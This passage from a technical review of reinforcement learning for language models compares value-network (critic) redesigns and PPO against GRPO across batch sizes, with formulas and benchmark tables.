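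Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effects of training-inference mismatch and stale samples separately. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. One sampler used weights rounded to 8 bits, which enlarges the mismatch. The other kept the initial weights throughout, so it fell further behind the model being trained.

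One of the corrections they tested, score centering, addresses a side effect of any mismatch. The pushes on all possible next tokens cancel only when a policy learns from its own samples. If another distribution supplies the samples, even a constant advantage moves the policy. Score centering subtracts this average push. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

| Method | Rounded sampler | Old sampler |
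|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Ratio to the sampler, capped at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Capped ratio and score centering | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The model solved 8.2 percent of problems before training and 46.5 percent after training on fresh, unrounded samples. PPO failed with the old sampler because this version of PPO measured its ratio against the trainer's policy just before each batch, which keeps the ratio near 1 however old the samples are. Marek and Ryabinin had earlier trained PPO successfully on old samples, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the policy the ratio is measured against.

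Li and colleagues also found that the mismatch from rounding stayed roughly constant, while the effect of old samples grew, because a biased update moves the policy further from the sampler, which biases the next update more. *Every Step Evolves* describes the mismatch between programs as growing too, and the gap widened in Ring-1T's GRPO run. Scale may explain the disagreement, since Li and colleagues' 40 steps on a small model left little time for a mismatch to build up.

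Their own method applies score centering to the mismatch and clips the change since sampling, measured from the sampler's weights. It also updates the sampler's weights when a batch's effective sample size falls below half its actual size. On the 0.6B model with the old sampler, the method solved 31.7 percent of problems, no better than the capped ratio with score centering. On a 1.7B model, updating the sampler prevented collapses that the clip alone did not, so part of the benefit came from fresher data.

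## Value networks redesigned for long reasoning

VC-PPO and VAPO made PPO work on long reasoning by training the value network better, but they kept the network's form, a language model with an extra output layer that predicts one number at every token. From late 2025, several teams checked such predictions against the policy's actual chances of success, or changed the network's size, output, inputs or training.

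### How wrong the predictions are

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted a value network's predictions along correct and incorrect responses to ten randomly chosen mathematics problems. The curves overlap for most of the response and separate only in the last few tokens. They call this the "tail effect" and argue that it makes credit depend on a token's position instead of its contribution.

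The plots alone don't show that the predictions are wrong. A failed response may have been as promising as a successful one until a late mistake, in which case the curves should overlap until that point. Judging the predictions requires knowing the policy's real chance of success at each point, which VinePPO had estimated by sampling continuations.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, made that comparison for a PPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base. They stopped each of 64 responses at 19 evenly spaced points. From every point, the policy wrote at least 128 continuations, and up to 256 if the margin of error was still above 4 percentage points. The real chance of success often rose or fell sharply between neighboring points while the predictions barely changed, a pattern the researchers call value flattening. During training, the value network became better at telling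 successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. This fits the VinePPO tests, where explained variance was high although the network ranked possible next steps little better than chance.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured only how often the predicted value and the real one moved in the same direction between neighboring points in a response. Guessing would be right half the time. PPO's value network was right 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last. In one response, the policy went from a correct statement about sin² x to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.99, but the predicted value rose by 0.04.

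With lambda at 1, such errors only add noise to the advantages, but with a lower lambda they also bias them.

### Training on fewer positions

Li and colleagues trace value flattening partly to the loss. With lambda at 1, every token in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. If $\bar v$ is the mean of the predictions $v_t$ over $T$ tokens, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

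The last term is the variance of the predictions, so any variation within a response adds to its loss. For predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 in a correct response, the loss is 0.2025 + 0.0325 = 0.235, and predicting 0.55 throughout would remove the 0.0325. Over many responses, predicting the real chance of success at each point still gives the lowest average error, but flat predictions may be easier to learn from one noisy outcome per response. The other suspected cause is that neighboring positions share nearly all their text, so they produce nearly identical updates.

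The proposed remedy, SP³O, computes the value loss only at points 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through a response, and also at 95 percent for long responses. This reduced the prediction error at the three main points by 36, 11 and 21 percent, respectively. The policy's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6 to 45.6 percent.

The redundancy explanation does not easily account for one ablation, in which training on three randomly placed positions gave 36.6 percent accuracy, slightly worse than training on every token. Random positions in a 2,000-token response are usually hundreds of tokens apart, so they should also avoid most of the redundancy. Reliably covering the end of the response may matter more than spacing, since adding the position 95 percent of the way through raised accuracy by 1.5 points and greatly reduced repetitive text.

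### Smaller networks: AsyPPO

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested value networks much smaller than the policy. A single network with 0.6 billion parameters could guide an 8B policy, though not as well as a full-sized value network. A single 1.7B network could not guide a 14B policy.

Averaging two networks is a common way to make predictions more reliable, but two copies of one pretrained model predict nearly the same values if they train on the same data. AsyPPO therefore splits the responses to each prompt evenly between the two networks. Both networks see every prompt, despite the abstract's phrase "disjoint prompt shards". With this split, two 1.7B networks could guide the 14B policy.

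AsyPPO also uses the gap between the two value networks' predictions. It excludes from the policy update the 20 percent of tokens where the networks agree most, on the theory that little remains to learn there. It applies the bonus for varied choices to all tokens except the 20 percent where they disagree most. With two 4B value networks and a 14B policy, AsyPPO scored about 3 points above GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. The smaller value networks also reduced peak memory by about 20 percent compared with ordinary PPO.

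AsyPPO's lead over GRPO may not come from the size of its networks, because the two token rules brought gains of about 6 and 7 points in separate tests. AsyPPO also needs several responses per prompt (32 worked well), so it loses PPO's ability to learn from a single response.

### A value network that reasons first: GenAC

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze an 8B policy and trained ordinary value networks of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten random seeds per size. Larger networks did not predict it more accurately. AsyPPO's scores improved with larger value networks, but those scores measured the policy's accuracy, not the value networks' prediction error.

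Shan and colleagues suspect that one pass through a network is too little computation to judge a half-finished solution. Complexity theory supports this for some constructed problems, under widely believed assumptions, but it doesn't show that limited computation is the obstacle in ordinary mathematics.

GenAC's value network is a language model that reasons in text about the partial solution and then gives an integer from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger policy is more likely to complete the same partial solution. The network first learns to imitate GPT-5's evaluations, then trains on real outcomes with a reward of $1 - (r - v)^2$, where $r$ is the outcome and $v$ the prediction. If the policy succeeds from some point 70 percent of the time, a prediction of 0.7 gets the highest average reward. After this training, the 8B network's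 mean squared error was 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5.

GenAC picked the best of eight candidate steps 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary value network and 12.5 percent for guessing. It evaluates segments of text instead of tokens to save computation, but an iteration still takes about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration. The improvement was modest for that much extra computation. On six mathematics tests, GenAC averaged 51.9 percent, 1.5 points more than VC-PPO after the same training.

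### Values as running totals: TPPO

TPPO keeps the single pass but changes the meaning of the output. At each token, the network gives an increment $f(s_i)$, and the value is the sum of all increments so far, converted into a probability by the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big)$$

This form follows from Bayes' rule. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value is the probability of success. Each token changes the log-odds of success by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in responses that go on to succeed to its probability in those that fail. If the chance of success is 0.5 and the next token is three times as likely in successful responses, the chance rises to 0.75. A second such token raises it to 0.9.

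With the policy frozen, TPPO predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for an ordinary network with the same loss function. In full training runs on mathematics, it scored 7.0 points above PPO with Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points above with Qwen3-8B-Base. The two-point improvement in prediction accuracy, which is still close to chance, seems too small to explain gains that large.

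### Showing the value network the answer

The value network is needed only during training, so it can take inputs that the policy never gets. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives it the reference answer. To judge a half-filled Sudoku grid, for example, an ordinary value network has to solve much of the puzzle itself, while one given the solution only has to compare the grid with it.

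The extra information $z$ must not bias the policy gradient. For a baseline $b$, this requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b(s_t, z)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;\big|\;s_t\,\big] = 0$$

The condition holds if $z$ is independent of the token $a_t$ given the text so far. A reference answer qualifies because it exists before the policy writes anything. Other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards, also qualify because the policy samples them separately. The response's own later tokens and reward don't, because they depend on $a_t$. A network given the reward could predict it exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) reports such a case, in which a value network with access to the response and its reward reached zero training loss, but its token values on held-out data were uncorrelated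 with those of the paper's own method.

Even with suitable information, the guarantee holds only if lambda is 1 or the value network is perfect. Venkatraman and colleagues set lambda to 1 in their main experiments with a 4B model. Extra information raised the reward on logic puzzles, program prediction and Sudoku. It helped most on Sudoku, where an ordinary value network had done worse than a group average. These rewards were measured on the training tasks, not on separate tests, using two or three seeds.

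Better value predictions don't always produce a better policy. In mathematics tests by Wei and colleagues, giving the value network extra information raised the share of reward variance it explained at the last token from 53 to 97 percent. But the policy's accuracy with and without that information differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096.

*Le Critique* also describes TETHER, which mixes the value network's prediction with the average reward of the other responses in the group. TETHER starts with the group average alone, then refits the mix after each batch to best predict rewards. This protects the policy while the value network's predictions are still poor. TETHER beat the ordinary value network on all four tasks and the group average on two.

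In a side experiment in the same paper, lowering lambda from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the reward on the logic puzzles, a result relevant to every recipe that sets lambda to 1. At 0.999888, the final reward keeps 40 percent of its weight over 8,192 tokens. Earlier comparisons of 1 with 0.99 or 0.95 could not have shown this benefit, since both lower values reduce that weight to practically zero.

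### One value for the whole response: SPPO

SPPO's value network predicts the chance of success, $V(x)$, from the prompt alone, instead of estimating a value at each token of the response. Every token then has the same advantage, $R - V(x)$. This is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation, and with a learned baseline in place of the group average. SPPO therefore needs only one response per prompt, and it reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast.

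To check the predictions, the researchers compared them with the policy's success rate over 64 attempts at each of 200 prompts. The correlation was 0.64, and the predictions were too cautious. For prompts the policy almost never solved, the network predicted about 0.5, so a failure that should have had almost no effect got an advantage of about −0.5. This error adds noise but no bias. For a 7B policy, a 1.5B value network worked at least as well as a 7B one, probably because rating a prompt's difficulty is easier than judging a partial solution.

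The table shows average accuracy on mathematics for the redesigns with published averages. Each paper used its own set of tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Redesign | Policy | PPO | GRPO | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP³O | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| SP³O | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| GenAC | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.4 (VC-PPO) | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| SPPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
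| SPPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The designers ran all these comparisons themselves. In all but one row, the lead over GRPO is 0.7 to 2.6 points. Some of the PPO baselines look weak. In the SPPO paper, for example, PPO training lowered the 1.5B model's score from 45.0 to 44.1 percent.

### Best Practice Critic Optimization

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for the causes of unstable training one at a time. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound recipe should reach a reward of nearly 1 on such a set, so failure to do so suggests a fault in the optimization.

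PPO with verl's default settings collapsed even with lambda at 1. Training became stable when the team limited the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of new to old probability. With a limit of 0.15, a token at 0.01 could rise to 0.16, whereas a ratio limit of 1.2 would cap it at 0.012. The team then deliberately lowered lambda to 0.99, which brought the instability back, and looked for changes to the value network that could make training stable again.

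One change was to keep predictions within the range of possible rewards. An ordinary output layer can predict values far above 1 or below 0 even if the reward is always 0 or 1. Qi and colleagues pass its output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}$$

An output of 0 gives a value of 0.5, an output of 1 gives 0.75, and no output gives a value of 1. The bound allowed the training reward to approach 1. TPPO's values have the same bounds, which may explain part of its lead over PPO.

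Training the value network on the final reward, as VC-PPO does, made the run even more stable. When the targets were computed with a lambda of 0.99, explained variance had risen to nearly 1 while the policy remained unstable. Those targets included the network's own predictions, so the network could match them easily even when they were wrong.

The team also dropped the whitening of advantages, which OpenAI's 2019 code used. As a policy gets better at solving its problems, the advantages should shrink, and so should the updates. If the standard deviation of the advantages falls to 0.05, whitening makes them 20 times larger, including the noise. Without whitening, the training reward was about the same, and accuracy on AIME 2025 problems held up better.

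In larger tests, Qi and colleagues compared the recipe with Dr. GRPO and with a value-network baseline that already used VC-PPO's separate lambdas and VAPO's length-adaptive lambda. All methods used the same update rule and the same number of responses. The recipe beat both baselines with the 1.5B model on 40,000 problems. It also beat Dr. GRPO with one 30B model and roughly matched it with another. On open-ended prompts, where another model graded the responses against a rubric, the recipe learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

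These comparisons are unusually well controlled, although they don't account for the computing resources the value network itself uses. Showing the value network the reference answer helped with 40,000 problems but led to earlier overfitting with 1,460. On the open-ended prompts, showing it the grading rubric did not improve the policy.

### SAO: one response per prompt for agents

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that call tools over many turns. Their responses vary widely in length, and GRPO can't use any response until the slowest one in its group is finished. By then the policy has changed. The paper's method, SAO, samples one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. Because SAO has no group average to use as a baseline, it depends on the value network for one.

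SAO updates the value network twice for every policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate. It freezes the network's attention layers, whose gradients were unstable, and trains the expert layers. Before reinforcement learning, SAO pretrains the value network on a large set of responses. A follow-up, *Li²SAO* (2026), notes that SAO depends on this large-scale pretraining.

SAO computes no values or advantages for tool output, because the policy doesn't write it. Instead, SAO links the last token before the output directly to the first token after it. If the value is 0.4 before a tool returns its result and 0.7 afterwards, the last token of the tool call has a one-step error of 0.3. The value after the output still depends on what the tool returned, so this method can't completely filter out the randomness of the environment, although Hou and colleagues say it filters that randomness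 out.

The policy update resembles INTELLECT-3's and, for mathematics, allows ratios from 0.7 to 6. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could run Python code while solving the problems.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO with one value update per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO with trainable attention layers | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| SAO with only the new update rule | 94.2 | 71.5 |
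| GRPO with the new update rule | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| Average of recent rewards per prompt, no value network | 79.8 | 55.3 |

With only the new update rule, SAO barely beat GRPO, so most of its lead comes from how it trains the value network. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8 percent and GRPO 27.0. Unlike SPPO's designers, Hou and colleagues found fine-grained values useful. After 400 steps, using a value for each token gave 89.8 percent on AIME 2025, while the better of two versions with one value per turn gave 87.3.

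### S3AC: up to 397 billion parameters

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest models. It found that pretraining the value network on the starting policy's responses gives it few long, correct examples. Of the 35B policy's responses above 24,000 tokens, only 5 percent were correct at the start of training, compared with 62 percent at step 1,600. S3AC therefore pretrains on responses from policies of different strengths, which made early predictions more accurate and led to a better final policy. The comparison also varied the amount of data, so the mix of policies may not be the only cause of the improvement.

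A second problem was that the new output layer, with only 2,048 parameters, accounted for more than 99 percent of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. Gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its norm is too large, therefore also shrank the updates to the rest of the network. Shen and colleagues raised the clipping threshold from 1 to 10 and initialized the layer's weights with standard deviation $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the network's width. Stiennon and colleagues printed the same formula for their reward model in 2020, and Hugging Face calls it a typo. The smaller weights lowered the early value loss from 0.72 to 0.45, but the final losses were close, at 0.21 and 0.24. Raising the clipping threshold did not change the final loss.

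S3AC also uses the value network to choose prompts. It combines the network's predicted chance of success with past results into an estimate $\hat p$, then accepts the prompt with a probability that rises with $4\hat p(1-\hat p)$. This factor is 1 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 0.36 for one it solves 10 percent of the time.

The baseline that uses groups of responses was GRPO-X, a version of GRPO with most of the newer improvements. The scores are averages over each model's tests, which include science and image-based problems for the two larger models.

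| Policy | GRPO-X | S3AC, groups | Best rival with one response | S3AC, one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.5 | 31.4 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 76.4 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 80.9 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 85.1 | 87.3 | not tested | not tested |

At 35B with groups, S3AC still scored 79.0 with randomly chosen prompts, so prompt selection accounts for only about 1.5 points of the lead. The 397B run didn't use prompt selection. Model size therefore doesn't seem to be an obstacle to using a value network. But each step took 27 to 40 percent longer than with GRPO-X, and runs were not systematically repeated with different seeds.

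### What the three recipes keep from 2020 and 2025

| Setting | 2020 summarization | VAPO (2025) | Best Practice Critic Optimization | SAO | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation of the value network | copy of the reward model | reward model, then pretraining | short warm-up | large-scale pretraining | pretraining on several policies |
| Gamma | 1 | 1 | 1 | not stated | 1 |
| Lambda for the value network | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
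| Lambda for the policy | 0.95 | adaptive, alpha 0.05 | adaptive, alpha 0.4 | adaptive, alpha 1.5 | adaptive, alpha 1.5 |
| Weight of the final reward at the first token | 9% (48 tokens) | 0.0000002% | 8% | 51% | 51% |
| Value learning rate, relative to the policy's | not stated | 2 times | 10 times | 5 times | 5 times |

All three keep the 2020 recipe's separate value network, squared-error loss and GAE formula, and S3AC also keeps value clipping. From 2025 work they take final-reward targets, a faster value network and VAPO's formula for lambda, though with a much larger alpha. In VAPO, early tokens depended almost entirely on the value network's predictions, whereas in SAO and S3AC the real outcome has about half the weight even at the first token. That seems a sensible correction, given how poorly value networks track changes within a response.

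Nobody has yet tested the three recipes against one another. SAO used batches of 128 responses, while S3AC used 4,096 or more, and the recipe that performs best at one batch size may not perform best at another.

### Released models of 2026

Most open-weight developers still train without a value network. Shen and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3, MiMo-V2.6 and Intern-S2-Preview as models trained for reasoning with critic-free methods. The exception is GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. Hou and colleagues, two of whom worked on SAO as interns at Z.AI, report that the company used the method in GLM-5.2's reinforcement learning for agent tasks. They do not say whether the model's other training stages also used a value network.

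## A controlled comparison of PPO and GRPO

Comparisons of PPO and GRPO usually use a single batch size. VAPO trained on 512 responses per policy update and SAO on 128, so their leads over GRPO may not hold at other sizes. Wei and colleagues tested this with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They varied the batch size, the policy's reliance on the value network and task complexity, while using the same policy objective for both methods.

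### One objective, three settings

PPO and GRPO started from the same policy and used the same objective, INTELLECT-3's version of IcePop masking. They differed mainly in how they computed advantages. GRPO usually sampled 16 responses per prompt and PPO only one, so a PPO batch of the same size contained more prompts.

PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive lambda with an alpha of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. At the first token of a long response, the final reward has a direct weight of 0.0045%, 14% or 51% respectively, so a small alpha means heavy bootstrapping.

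| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | small two-layer network | Qwen2.5-3B, base model | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Training tasks | Pendulum and HalfCheetah | 10,000 problems | 14,101 tasks |
| Longest rollout | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
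| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In Pendulum, the policy swings a pole upright and balances it. In HalfCheetah, it controls the six joints of a simulated runner. The researchers gave the reward only at the end of each episode, as in the language tasks. The terminal agents ran shell commands on an isolated computer, and hidden tests checked the result.

In the language tasks, the researchers pretrained the value networks and gave them information hidden from the policy: reference solutions in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state for terminal agents. The extra information hardly changed accuracy in mathematics. The researchers did not test its effect for the agents, so the agents' PPO results may depend on it.

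### Alignment and noise scale

A gradient estimate can be wrong in its direction or its size. Optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel out the gradient's size, so Wei and colleagues studied direction. They measured the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Their account describes each method with two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true one. Bootstrapping from wrong predictions lowers it, and a larger batch can't restore it. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine is approximately

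$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The formula comes from treating the batch gradient as the average gradient plus noise. The noise cancels on average, so the batch gradient's component in the true direction has an expected length of $c$ times the length of the average gradient. Noise also makes the batch gradient's expected squared length $1+\nu/B$ times that of the average gradient. Dividing the component's expected length by the square root of this expected squared length gives the formula. It is an approximation because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages.

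GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has an alignment of 1, since its group baseline changes only the length of the average gradient. If PPO has a lower alignment and a sufficiently low noise scale, it leads at small batches, and GRPO overtakes it at

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2}$$

where $P$ stands for PPO and $G$ for GRPO.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. PPO with heavy bootstrapping has 0.8 and 500, and PPO with light bootstrapping has 0.95 and 1,000. The expected cosines are as follows:

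| Rollouts per update | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 256 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 2,167 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

GRPO overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO at about 2,167 rollouts, or (0.64 × 2,000 − 500) / 0.36, and lightly bootstrapped PPO only at about 8,256. If PPO's alignment were also 1, GRPO would never overtake it, but the two would become nearly equal at large batches.

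Longer tasks should move the crossover to larger batches, because the upper bound on the gradient's variance grows with the number of actions. The gradient of a rollout is its reward times a sum with one term per action. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the noise scales of both methods doubled, the crossover batch size would also double.

### Measured gradients in the control tasks

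To test the formula, Wei and colleagues froze policies during training and estimated each policy's true gradient from about two million episodes. They then measured $c$ and $\nu$ at a batch size of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosines at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. These are 41-fold and 28-fold increases for a 40-fold increase in episode length, so the noise scale grew roughly in proportion to length over the whole range.

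In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO from the 500th update on, and heavy bootstrapping reduced alignment more as training continued. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the value network made the direction worse without reducing the noise. *Explained Variance Policy Optimization*, or *EVPO* (2026), addresses a related problem, in which an inaccurate value network adds more noise than it removes.

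The researchers didn't measure alignment or noise scale for the language models. They measured some gradient cosines in mathematics, but only to check the choice of group size. In the language runs, AdamW and slightly outdated samples also weaken the link between a gradient's direction and the progress it brings. The theory is therefore well supported in the control tasks but is only a plausible explanation of the language results.

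### Which method led at which batch size

The table shows the language models' average test scores, in percent. The mathematics scores cover five tests, and the terminal scores cover Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite.

| Setting | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, alpha 0.1 | PPO, alpha 0.5 | PPO, alpha 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
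| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 rollouts per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 or more rollouts per update, GRPO was ahead of heavily bootstrapped PPO and about level with the other two PPO versions. For terminal agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods were within 0.6 points of one another at the largest batch size.

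Part of PPO's lead at the smallest batch size comes from how GRPO forms groups. With 4 rollouts, GRPO used two problems with two responses each. If the policy solves each problem 20 percent of the time, both responses get the same reward in 68 percent of groups. In 46 percent of batches this happens in both groups, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal, while PPO can still learn from such batches.

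PPO's 5.9-point lead for terminal agents is less certain than it looks. On 500 held-out tasks from the training collection, the same PPO run led GRPO by only 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. PPO with an alpha of 0.5 led by 5.1 points on those tasks, close to its 4.6-point lead on the tests, so PPO does seem to have an advantage at this batch size. But each result comes from one training run, and repeated evaluations of that run don't measure how much results would vary between runs.

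The next table shows how the comparison changed with batch size in all settings. The researchers count a method as leading if its average score is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference. For settings where the two methods tied at the largest batch size tested, "Tie from" gives the batch size from which PPO no longer led.

| Setting | Alpha 0.1 | Alpha 0.5 | Alpha 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
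| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | tie from 65,536 | tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | tie from 16,384 | PPO leads at the largest size |
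| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | tie from 256 | PPO leads at the largest size | PPO leads at the largest size |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | tie from 1,024 | tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | not tested | tie from 2,048 | tie from 2,048 |

Heavy bootstrapping generally let GRPO overtake PPO sooner, and longer episodes delayed the crossover, as the theory predicts. The comparison between mathematics and terminal agents is weaker evidence. With an alpha of 0.5, PPO lost its lead between 256 and 1,024 rollouts in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 for terminal agents. These ranges overlap, so the order could result from the sizes tested. The two settings also differ in their models, data and training, and each used only one starting model.

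The theory also doesn't easily explain the results on the longest HalfCheetah episodes. With a noise scale of 4,032, GRPO's expected cosine at 65,536 rollouts is 0.97, yet lightly bootstrapped PPO still led. The noise scale may have been higher late in training, or small differences may have added up over 5,000 updates. An analysis of one frozen policy can't capture either effect.

In the control tasks, PPO with a lambda of 1 scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with an alpha of 1.5 at every batch size. Using the value network only as a baseline thus worked about as well on these tasks as also using it for a little bootstrapping.

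### What the value network costs

Wei and colleagues estimated the H100 GPU-hours each run would need if no GPU sat idle. For terminal agents, PPO with an alpha of 0.5 and 128 rollouts per update took 91 GPU-hours and scored 33.8 percent. GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9 percent.

These estimates leave out the value network's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and which all the PPO runs shared. With pretraining included, training a single agent with PPO would take about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. PPO used 41,600 rollouts, including those for pretraining, and GRPO used 102,400. The estimates also leave out the processor time needed to run the agents' commands. That time grows with the number of rollouts, so including it would increase PPO's advantage in this comparison.

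At 2,048 rollouts, PPO and GRPO scored the same, but PPO used 22 to 41 percent more compute. That is close to the extra time per step that Shen and colleagues measured for S3AC. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts had the highest average score of all runs and used less compute than any run with 4,096.

A value network can also save compute by scoring unfinished responses, a use not tested in these runs. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used one this way in *Trust the Critic More* and passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less compute for generating text.

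The efficiency comparison is also weakened because all runs in a language setting used the same policy learning rate, 10⁻⁶, and the same number of updates. A larger batch can usually support larger steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO on a 30B model in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, they needed 67 percent more responses to reach the same accuracy. When they also raised the learning rate by a factor of √2, they needed about as many responses as with the original batch, and training took 9.5 hours instead of 16.9.

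GRPO's run with 512 rollouts might therefore have needed less compute to reach its score with a higher learning rate, which would shrink PPO's fourfold advantage. But 10⁻⁶ may be too high for batches of 4 or 16 in mathematics, which would hurt GRPO more if its gradients are noisier. Comparisons at the same batch size are less affected because both methods used the same learning rate, though that rate may have suited one of them better.

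### Other comparisons in control tasks and agents

Different batch sizes explain an apparent contradiction between two studies of control tasks. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler methods on five tasks, with ten seeds each. PPO clearly performed best on every task except CartPole, a short balancing task. But their main comparison used only eight parallel episodes. PPO also updated after every 128 steps, while the other methods waited for complete episodes, so PPO got more updates on long tasks. In addition, the episodes in a group started from different states, which makes their average return a poor baseline.

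*Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of parallel episodes from 1 to 128, using the group's average return at the same time step as the baseline. In HalfCheetah, PPO scored higher with 4 episodes (1,346 points to 1,032), and the group baseline scored higher with 128 (2,774 to 1,517). In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, the lead changed between 16 and 32 episodes. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern, although the crossovers here came at much smaller batches than in their longer HalfCheetah tasks. Rewards here arrived at every step instead of only at the end, so a crossover batch size measured in one setup is a poor guide to another. PPO's HalfCheetah score also fell from 1,346 to 736 between 4 and 16 episodes, which suggests that PPO was not well tuned.

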